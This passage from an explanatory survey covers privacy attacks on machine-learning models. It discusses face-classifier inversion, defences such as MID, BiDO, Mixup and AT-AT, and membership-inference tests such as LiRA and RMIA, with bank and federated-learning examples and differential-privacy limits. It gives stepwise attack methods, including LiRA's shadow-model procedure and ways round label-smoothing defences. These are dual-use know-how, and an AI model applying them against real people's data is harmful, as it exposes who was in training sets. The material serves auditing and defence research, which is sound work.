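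Recovering an actual training record would be the most serious outcome. Wen and colleagues found that none of the ten attacks they reviewed could do this exactly. They paired each reconstruction with the most similar training photograph of the same person. For an early generator-based attack on a model trained on 20,000 celebrity photographs, the average squared error was 0.088, a typical pixel error of about 30% of the brightness range. The best reconstructions from activations had an error of about 2%. (Pixel errors exaggerate the difference, because a good likeness in another pose also scores badly.)

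Wen and colleagues also measured coverage, the share of training photographs that were the closest match to some reconstruction. It fell from 61% with 2,000 training photographs to 32% with 20,000. Even the lower figure overstates how much the attacks recover, because a photograph counts however poor the match is. They conclude that the attacks capture general information about the training data, not the details of individual photographs.

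One of the ten attacks does try to recover actual training records. It relies on a proof that, for certain simple two-class networks trained in an idealised way, the final parameters are a weighted sum of terms, each from one training example. An attacker can then search for examples whose weighted terms add up to the known parameters. In tests by Wen and colleagues, this attack also failed to reconstruct the data exactly.

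### How the success rates fell

Researchers usually judge a reconstruction by checking whether a second classifier, trained on the same private photographs, identifies it as the target person. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* that this second classifier makes many of the same mistakes as the first. When one wrongly identifies an image as the target, the other often does too, although a person would see somebody else.

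They replaced the second classifier with Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose AI model from Google. It received the reconstruction and four real photographs of the target, and had to answer whether they showed the same person. The researchers re-scored 27 setups, including these:

| Attack | Training data | Generator trained on | Second classifier | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPA | FaceScrub (530 people) | Flickr photographs | 91.4% | 28.4% |
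| IF-GMI | FaceScrub | Flickr photographs | 95.9% | 34.5% |
| IF-GMI | FaceScrub | faces in works of art | 72.5% | 1.6% |
| PLG-MI | CelebA (1,000 people) | Flickr photographs | 88.7% | 48.5% |
| PLG-MI | CelebA | other people in CelebA | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| PPA | dog breeds | animal photographs | 82.0% | 74.6% |

No setup reached 80% attack success with Gemini as the judge. Success rates fell less when the generator had learned from photographs like the private ones, as it would for the two companies if their door cameras take similar pictures. The label-only attack BREP-MI fell only from 80.9% to 72.9%, close to the white-box results on CelebA.

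Ho and colleagues also tested Gemini, the judge, on real photographs. It matched 93.8% of pairs that showed the same person and wrongly matched 4.4% of pairs that didn't. The 1.6% in the table is below that false-match rate, so the generator trained on works of art probably recovered nobody.

The researchers also asked four people to look at 300 reconstructions and kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. Gemini accepted 95% of the images that people had accepted, but also 23% of those they had rejected, so it may be too lenient. However, the second classifier's false-positive rate was 43.7% when measured against people's judgments, lower than almost all the rates (41% to 99%) measured against Gemini's. The size of the correction is therefore less certain than its direction.

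The explanation that the two classifiers share mistakes is based on the second classifier accepting 89% of the PPA images that Gemini rejected, but only 0.9% of photographs of strangers labeled with random names. However, nobody chose the strangers to look like the people named. A rejected reconstruction may have the right jaw and hair and still not be a good enough likeness, so some of the 89% are probably near misses.

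A 28% rate is still serious for a victim, because the attacker can make dozens of pictures of the same person and several may be good. But the attacker doesn't have the real photographs that Gemini had, so it can't easily tell which pictures are good.

Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) show in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* that the usual test can also be too strict. They scored the same images with the usual classifier and then with one that had undergone adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the model so that it learns to rely on features people can see. With the second classifier, the success rate for an undefended FaceScrub model fell from 82.3% to 46.3%. For a target model that had itself undergone strong adversarial training, it rose from 43.0% to 90.1%. Making a model harder to fool may therefore also make the faces in its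 training data easier to reconstruct.

### Defences built into training

Smith and colleagues tested examples of four kinds of training-time defence against inversion, first with PPA and then with two simple changes to the attack: a different loss and steps ten times larger. The results are for ResNet-152 networks trained on FaceScrub, and the last column gives the highest rate that any version of the attack achieved.

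| Defence | Classifier's accuracy | Standard PPA | Strongest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.3% | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| MID (limits information) | 95.0% | 39.1% | 59.0% |
| BiDO (limits information) | 92.0% | 75.4% | 87.6% |
| Negative label smoothing | 91.1% | 10.5% | 69.2% |
| Trap-MID (decoys) | 92.6% | 40.1% | 87.3% |
| Mixup (blended photographs) | 97.1% | 48.8% | 90.6% |

These rates come from the second-classifier test, so they probably overstate how many faces a person would recognise. But the improvement from adapting the attack isn't only a scoring effect, because the distance between the reconstructed and real faces, measured with another face-recognition network, also fell from 1.22 to 0.80 for negative label smoothing. The standard attack on the undefended model gave a distance of 0.81.

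#### Limiting the information

MID and BiDO penalise the model during training if its internal values or outputs depend too closely on the input. The penalty is meant to make the model retain less information about the training photographs, so that an attacker can recover less from it.

Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, found that the defences don't work by reducing dependence. They measured dependence at four points in the network, using the same statistic as BiDO. BiDO's values were slightly higher than those of the undefended model. When they changed BiDO's settings so that the value at the first point fell from 73.7 to 2.2, the attack's success rate rose from 78.0% to 81.5%.

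They also trained a model on FaceScrub with the names shuffled, so that it could only memorise. It classified 99.6% of the training photographs correctly and 0.1% of new ones, and the attack failed. But shuffling also puts photographs of many different people in each class, so there is no single face for the attack to find. The experiment shows that memorising doesn't help this kind of inversion, but other attacks might still recover the training photographs.

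On FaceScrub, MID cut the strongest attack's success by 38 percentage points without reducing accuracy. On CelebA, however, the strongest attack succeeded more often against MID (78.1%) than against an undefended model (69.5%).

#### Altered label smoothing

A classifier is normally trained to give the right person a score of 1 and everybody else 0. Negative label smoothing sets the targets slightly above 1 for the right person and slightly below 0 for the others. Scores can't go above 1 or below 0, so the model becomes extremely confident as it is trained towards these targets. The attack's search then reaches a high score while the face is still wrong, and changing the face further barely raises the score.

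Smith and colleagues countered the defence by using the same technique in the attack. If the search aims for a score of 1.05 instead of 1, the gradient on the target class's output is proportional to 1.05 − P_c, where P_c is the classifier's probability for that class, which never falls below 0.05. The success rate rose from 10.5% to 69.2% on FaceScrub, but only from 34.0% to 35.9% on CelebA.

Zhang and colleagues restored the signal another way, by dividing the classifier's raw outputs by a constant before converting them into scores. This doesn't change which person the classifier names. As they raised the constant from 4 to 35, the attack's success against overconfident defended models rose from 29% to 84%. They did this to test their explanation of why such defences work, but a client with its own copy of the classifier could do the same.

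The overconfidence also makes the door system less safe. Zhang and colleagues set a threshold that let in 95% of known people and showed both models photographs of strangers. The undefended model accepted 19% of the strangers, and the model with negative label smoothing accepted 98%.

#### Decoys and blended photographs

Trap-MID trains the classifier to respond to an artificial pattern as if it were the target person, so the attack's search finds the pattern instead of the face. An attack with larger steps and a different loss got past this defence, and it did better against Trap-MID (87.3%) than the standard attack did against an undefended classifier.

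Mixup trains the classifier on blends of two photographs to output scores in the same proportion, for example 0.7 for one person and 0.3 for the other. Zhang and colleagues reported in November 2026 that it reduced PPA's success from 85.9% to 10.9% on FaceScrub, and from 73.3% to 19.0% on CelebA. The classifier's accuracy fell by 1.8 percentage points on FaceScrub and 4.1 on CelebA, where several other defences reduced it by 10 to 16 points. Mixup also made the model less confident about people who were not in its training data.

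Smith and colleagues had already raised the attack's success against a Mixup model to 90.6%. Their model was easier to invert even with the standard attack, so it may have used milder blending. Zhang and colleagues tested only standard attacks, and their stronger version may have the same weakness.

#### Relying on features that people can't see

Classifiers can recognise people from visible features, such as the shape of a nose, or from faint patterns that predict the right name but mean nothing to a human. Torp and colleagues argue that MID, BiDO and a similar defence offer protection because, as a side effect, they push the model towards the faint patterns, which an attacker can't turn into a face.

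To test this, the researchers reversed adversarial training so that the model learned to rely more on the faint patterns. Their method, AT-AT, reduced the attack's success rate from 84% to 6.5%. Adapting the attack didn't help on FaceScrub, where its success rate stayed at 5.8% and the classifier's accuracy was 94.1%. These results come from the team that invented the method, but Zhang and colleagues also found it effective in three of four settings, with attack success rates of 21% to 34%.

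The drawback is that such a model is easy to fool. When Zhang and colleagues changed each pixel by at most 0.0005, the AT-AT model's accuracy fell to zero, while the undefended model's was 84.7%. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that change is about an eighth of the smallest brightness step in an ordinary image file. With changes of 0.0025, still less than one step, the undefended model's accuracy was only 5.6%. This weakness may matter little where nobody expects a classifier to withstand deliberately altered images.

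#### Differential privacy

Zhang et al., Smith et al. and Torp et al. don't include a differentially private model in their comparisons, so there is little evidence on how well differential privacy stops modern inversion attacks.

A differential privacy guarantee usually covers one record, which can be a problem for face recognition because one person may appear in many photographs. FaceScrub's training set has 34,090 photographs of 530 people, or about 64 each. If training protects each photograph with ε = 1, the guarantee for all of one person's photographs together weakens to ε = 64. Including that person could then change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e^64, so the guarantee gives them effectively no protection.

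The companies could instead protect each person's data as a whole. With ε = 1, the classifier would then be at most e (about 2.7) times as likely to name an employee correctly as if it had never seen that employee. If it would otherwise guess at random among 530 people, its chance of being right would be at most about 0.5%, too low to open the doors for employees.

This conflict arises because each class is one person. A model that diagnoses a disease from thousands of patients' scans doesn't depend on any one patient, so hospitals could protect all of each patient's data and still get useful predictions. Inverting such a model would produce only a typical picture of the disease.

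## Statistical tests of who was in the training data

If the two banks from the first section inverted their approve-or-refuse model, they would learn little more than what a typical applicant looks like. But each bank can also use its copy of the model to test whether a particular application was in the training data. If it was, and the record isn't the bank's own, the applicant must be a customer of the other bank.

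The 2017 shadow-model attack trained a classifier to tell members of the training set from non-members. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) turned the problem into a statistical hypothesis test, and much later work builds on it.

### Two explanations for a confident prediction

Suppose the first bank has someone's full application and knows the outcome. Its copy of the model gives the correct outcome a probability of 0.95. The model may have trained on this record and partly memorised it, or the case may be easy to predict.

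To choose between these explanations, the bank needs to know what the model would do in each case. Imagine training the model hundreds of times on different samples of applicants, with this record in half of the samples. The models that trained on the record produce one distribution of outputs, and the others produce a second. The bank compares how well the real model's output fits each of them:

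Λ = p(output | record in the training data) / p(output | record not in the training data)

According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, no other test based on the same output finds more members at the same rate of false positives. The lemma assumes that the bank knows both distributions exactly. In practice, it has to estimate them with shadow models, and Carlini and colleagues call the result the likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA:

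1. The attacker collects records like those in the training data and draws many random samples from them. It adds the target record to half of the samples.
2. It trains one shadow model on each sample, typically 256 in all.
3. It runs every shadow model on the target record and notes the probability p of the correct outcome. It converts p into a score, ln(p/(1 − p)), because probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1 while these scores roughly follow a bell curve.
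4. It calculates the average and the spread of the scores for each half of the shadow models, which gives it two bell curves.
5. It runs the real model on the record, converts the result in the same way, and divides the height of the "in" curve at that score by the height of the "out" curve. If the ratio is above a chosen threshold, it concludes that the record was in the training data.

Suppose the "in" scores average 3 and the "out" scores average 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. A probability of 0.95 gives a score of about 3, which is about seven times as likely for a member as for a non-member. A score of 2 is equally likely for both, so it gives the bank no evidence either way.

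The separate curves for each record are the main improvement. Older attacks applied one threshold to every record, so they mistook easy cases for members. An applicant who resembles thousands of others might score 3 whether or not the model trained on the application, while a 97-year-old with an unusual income might score −1 as a non-member and 3 as a member. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) also concludes that using a separate threshold for each record greatly improves the attack.

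The attacker can test many people with the same shadow models by putting each person's record in a random half of the training sets. Carlini and colleagues needed six minutes to train a model on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, so training 256 models would take about a day on one machine. An "offline" version takes less compute and trains only models that haven't seen the target record. It then estimates how often a non-member would score as high as the target record does on the real model.

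### Why average accuracy misleads

Researchers used to judge these attacks by how often they were right when half of the tested records were members. In the example, the best threshold by this measure is 2, halfway between the averages. With it, the attack is right 84% of the time but wrongly flags 16% of non-members. An attacker who wants to limit false positives to 0.1% has to raise the threshold to 4.09, and then finds only about 14% of members.

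The second attacker looks much worse until the two test a realistic population. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 people in a town were in the training data:

| Threshold | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84 | 1,571 | 5% |
| 4.09 | 14 | 10 | 58% |

Carlini and colleagues make the same point with two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random about the rest, and the other has a 50.05% chance of being right about each user. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first threatens anyone's privacy. They recommend reporting the share of training-set members that an attack identifies at a false-positive rate of 0.1% or less.

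Measured this way, earlier attacks on image models did badly. The table also includes CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: average accuracy | CIFAR-10: members found at 0.1% false positives | CIFAR-100: average accuracy | CIFAR-100: members found at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One loss threshold for everybody | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
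| Shadow-model attack of 2017 | 59.6% | 0.3% | 74.5% | 1.6% |
| A threshold for each record (2019) | 56.3% | 1.7% | 69.1% | 7.4% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 82.6% | 27.6% |

The attack in the third row has the lowest average accuracy but finds far more members than the two above it. The attack in the first row looks for records on which the model's error, called the loss, is low. When Carlini and colleagues took the 1% of CIFAR-10 photographs with the lowest loss, only 48% were members, slightly worse than chance. The 1% with the highest loss were all non-members, so the attack is good at identifying records that were not in the training data.

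The offline version of LiRA found 7.1% of CIFAR-10 members, compared with 8.4% for the full version.

### Cheaper successors

LiRA remains the reference point for these tests. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (September 2026) describes it as the closest practical approximation to a record's true vulnerability. But LiRA needs many shadow models. With only two, it does little better than random guessing, according to *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*.

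*Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri, 2023) introduced RMIA, the main successor to LiRA. RMIA compares the target record with other people's records. Suppose the real model gives the applicant's correct outcome a probability of 0.9, and a few shadow models give it 0.6 on average. The ratio is 1.5. The attacker calculates the same ratio for thousands of random records that were not in the training data. If the applicant's ratio is higher than 99.9% of theirs, the attacker can call the applicant a member with an expected false-positive rate of about 0.1%. This comparison lets RMIA use fewer shadow models than LiRA.

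The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 members found at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, ten times stricter than before.

| Shadow models | LiRA, offline | LiRA, full | RMIA, offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48% | – | 1.19% |
| 2 | 0.67% | 0.76% | 1.71% |
| 4 | 0.97% | 1.38% | 2.91% |
| 127 (254 for full LiRA) | 1.37% | 3.39% | 4.18% |

*PrivacyGuard* (2025), a toolkit for auditing models, also reports that RMIA does better when the attacker has only one or two shadow models. The ranking is less clear with hundreds. With 254 models, the full version of RMIA found 11.35% of CIFAR-100 members and LiRA found 10.85%, but both results varied by about two points between target models. Zarifzadeh and colleagues also ran offline LiRA with its inventors' code and got much weaker results than the inventors had published.

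Other researchers prefer LiRA when they have enough compute to run it. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, cite a comparison in which LiRA found substantially more members than RMIA at a 0.1% false positive rate with more than 128 shadow models.

LiRA and RMIA both depend on knowing how the owner trained the target model and what the data look like. *ImpMIA* (2025) tested them without that knowledge and without telling the attacker what share of the records were members. At a false-positive rate of zero, LiRA found 0.17% of CIFAR-10 members and RMIA found 0.01%. With that knowledge and 254 shadow models, Zarifzadeh and colleagues had measured 2.01% for LiRA and 3.15% for RMIA.

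### What makes members easier to find

Overfitting makes a model easier to attack, but the usual measure of it, the gap between accuracy on training data and on new data, predicts the risk poorly. Carlini and colleagues found two models with identical gaps, one of which was 100 times as vulnerable as the other. Jebreel and Sánchez predict the risk better by using the loss. Their standard CIFAR-10 model was only 6 percentage points less accurate on new photographs than on its training data, but its average loss was 71 times as high on the new photographs.

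Unusual records are also easier to identify as training data. Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 photographs with random wrong labels to a training set of 50,000. Their "in" and "out" scores were much further apart than those of ordinary photographs, because a model is unlikely to give a wrong label unless it has memorised it. Correctly labelled photographs from a slightly different collection fell in between. Niu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Different Membership Inference Attacks with a Comprehensive Benchmark*, ran 15 attacks in 588 scenarios and found that the attacks worked better when the records in a dataset were further apart.

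On CIFAR-10, LiRA gained little from using more than 64 shadow models and quickly got worse with fewer. The shadow models don't need to match the target's design exactly. When Carlini and colleagues attacked a model that someone else had trained, using shadow models with a different number of layers reduced the share of members found only from 5% to 4%. Training the shadow models on records that didn't overlap with the target's training data made no difference, but training them on records from a different source made the attack less effective.

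### Attacks on well-trained models

Jebreel and Sánchez argue that earlier tests exaggerated the risk because the target models were too confident about their training data. They trained models with stronger standard measures against overfitting, such as randomly altering the photographs and switching off some neurons during training. They then added transfer learning, in which a model already trained on a large public dataset is trained briefly on the private data.

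| Data | Training | Accuracy on new data | Members found at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | as in the original LiRA tests | 93.6% | 10.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | less overfitting | 94.1% | 2.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | less overfitting, transfer learning | 97.0% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | as in the original LiRA tests | 69.3% | 15.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | less overfitting | 68.2% | 3.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | less overfitting, transfer learning | 83.6% | 2.4% |
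| Traffic signs | as in the original LiRA tests | 98.7% | 0.27% |
| Traffic signs | less overfitting, transfer learning | 98.9% | 0.11% |
| Shopping histories | as in the original LiRA tests | 94.9% | 4.5% |
| Shopping histories | less overfitting | 93.2% | 0.8% |

Random guessing would find 0.1%, so the attack did little better than chance on the best traffic-sign model. Transfer learning improved both accuracy and privacy, whereas Carlini and colleagues had found more accurate models easier to attack. They trained all their models from scratch, which may explain the difference.

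The few members that LiRA still finds are also less certain than they look. An attacker who can't see how the real model scores its members has to choose the threshold from shadow models, and that threshold carries over less well to better-trained targets. Jebreel and Sánchez aimed for a false-positive rate of 0.001% on CIFAR-10 and assumed that 10% of the tested records were members. With transfer learning, an average of 71% of the flagged photographs were members across 256 target models. A few of those models produced far more false positives than the rest, so the share would fall to about 35% if all the flags were pooled.

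The list of vulnerable people also changes when the owner retrains the model. Jebreel and Sánchez repeated the experiment 12 times with different random starting points. Of the 4,833 photographs that LiRA flagged at least once, it flagged only 367 every time. The ranking of photographs from most to least vulnerable was more stable. An owner who wants to protect the people most at risk should therefore rank the records and protect a generous share from the top.

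In the largest test so far, *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 language models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters on text from the web. They report the AUC, the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5, and the example with averages of 3 and 1 gives 0.92.

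When models were trained on a normal amount of text for a single pass, the attack's AUC stayed below 0.7 for all of them. Larger models weren't consistently easier to attack, as the AUC was 0.699 with 85 million parameters and 0.553 with a billion. Doubling the number of shadow models from 128 to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%, so using even more would probably not have changed the result.

Repeating the training data made a much bigger difference. For a model with 140 million parameters, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass through the data to 0.797 after ten. Banks and hospitals have far less data than is available on the web, and they usually train on their data for many passes.

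Identifying a text as a member of the training data is also easier than getting the model to reproduce it. Among the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked highest for one model, 713 were members. Hayes and colleagues estimated that it would take about 230,000 attempts to get the model to reproduce even the most exposed of these texts with 90% confidence.

### Who would need the attack

Like Yu and colleagues, Luo and colleagues rule out membership inference between the bank and the fintech company, writing that it "does not exist in vertical FL" (federated learning). They are right about the two companies, but only because both already know whose records are in the training data from matching the record IDs. That knowledge can be sensitive. If the partner were a debt-advice service, the bank would learn, before any training began, which of its customers had asked for help with debts.

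*Vertical Federated Learning without Revealing Intersection Membership* (2021) proposes to close this gap with private set union, a protocol that lines up everyone on either list without showing the parties which people are on both. Luo and colleagues' argument doesn't apply here, because the bank doesn't know which customers the partner really has and so has a reason to look for signs of them in the joint model's predictions.

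The argument doesn't cover outsiders either. Suppose a loan broker can submit customers' IDs to the joint model and see the scores. The broker took no part in the matching, so it doesn't already know who was in the training data. It can get a score without knowing a person's deposits, because the companies look up the features themselves, but it would need the deposits to run shadow models on that person. Without them, it can't estimate how easy the person's case is to predict and has to use one threshold for everybody, the method that found almost no members at low false-positive rates. A broker that has both companies' data about a person could run the full attack.

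The attack is a more obvious threat in horizontal learning, where neither bank knows who the other's customers are. Each bank also has almost everything LiRA requires. It knows the model's design and training recipe, and it can train shadow models on its own applicants' data.

The bank even has an advantage that Jebreel and Sánchez considered unrealistic for an outsider. It knows that its own past applicants were in the training data and that its newer ones were not, so it can set the threshold on the real model. It would need several thousand newer applicants to measure a false-positive rate of 0.1% with any confidence. The threshold may also be wrong for the other bank's customers if they are, for example, younger or poorer than the first bank's.

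Bai, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, explain that most attacks in federated systems happen during training, when clients and the server see a new version of the model every round. The clients or server can track how the model's error on a record changes between versions, or look for traces of the record in the updates. A malicious participant can also alter its own updates to make other people's records easier to detect.

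Bai and colleagues review several defences, including secure aggregation, which lets the server add up the clients' updates without seeing any one of them. It helps little when there are only two banks, because each can subtract its own update from the total to find the other's. With a hundred banks, the updates are hard to separate, and a bank that detects a customer's record in the training data learns only that one of the other 99 has that customer. Secure aggregation doesn't change the finished model, so it doesn't protect against tests run on that model.

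### Differentially private training

Differential privacy limits membership inference directly. To the factor of e^ε described earlier, the usual definition adds a small allowance, δ, for cases in which the guarantee fails. The limit applies to any result, including an attacker's conclusion that a record was in the training data, which gives

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ.

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, with a negligible δ, the limits are:

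| ε | Most members an attacker can find | Highest possible average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 88.1% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 98.2% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

At ε = 8, the formula gives an upper limit of 298%, which has no effect because a rate can't exceed 100%. The 99.97% limit comes from applying the same rule to the members that the attacker misses. At ε = 1, an attack could be right 73% of the time on average and still identify almost no members at a low false-positive rate.

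This is the only defence in this section whose limit holds for every record, however unusual, and against any attacker, including a client that has the parameters and unlimited time.

The usual method is DP-SGD. At each training step, the owner calculates how each record in a small batch would change the model, shrinks any change longer than a fixed length, sums the changes and adds random noise.

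Jebreel and Sánchez write that the method takes much more computation and inevitably makes models less accurate, which limits its use in practice. To see why accuracy falls, suppose a model has a million parameters, each record's change has a length of at most 1, and the noise on each parameter has a standard deviation of 1. The total noise then has a length of about 1,000. In a batch of 250 records, the useful changes add up to a length of at most 250, so the noise is at least four times as long. With a batch of 10,000, the useful changes can be ten times as long as the noise. Some of the noise cancels out over many steps, but a bank with few customers and a large model still loses the most accuracy.

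Weak guarantees may still be worth having. Carlini and colleagues report preliminary evidence that noise too weak to give a meaningful ε might still stop LiRA. In Jebreel and Sánchez's tests, measures against overfitting also made LiRA much less effective and sometimes improved the model's accuracy, but they don't guarantee protection against a better attack.

Auditors can use the formula in reverse to get a lower limit on ε from an attack's results. If an attack finds 14% of members at a 0.1% false positive rate, as in the example, ε must be at least ln(138), or about 4.9. *PrivacyGuard* turns attack results into such lower limits. If the attack fails, the auditor can't conclude that ε is small, because a stronger attack might succeed.

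### Hiding the scores

Many defences that need less computation leave the model as it is and alter its output so that members' scores look like non-members'. The purifying autoencoder described earlier was originally one of these. Most try to keep the predicted class the same because the model's users need it, but an attacker can test for membership using the class alone.

The simplest label-only attack guesses "member" whenever the model's label is correct. The shopping model in the 2017 study correctly labelled 99.9% of its training records and 65.9% of new ones, so this guess would be right 67% of the time if half of the tested records were members. A defence that never changes the label can't make this attack less accurate. In tests by Niu and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a label-only attack's true-positive rate was 32.8 points higher than its false-positive rate, compared with 34.5 points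 for an attack that used the scores. On CIFAR-100, the label-only attack did better, with 70.6 points against 58.5.

These are average results. The simple guess can't identify anybody with confidence, because it would wrongly flag 65.9% of the shopping model's non-members. More elaborate versions query altered copies of a record, count how many keep the correct label, and use the count as a rough score. Carlini and colleagues left open whether label-only attacks work at low false-positive rates, so hiding the model's scores may still protect individuals from a customer who can only query the model, though not from a client that holds it.
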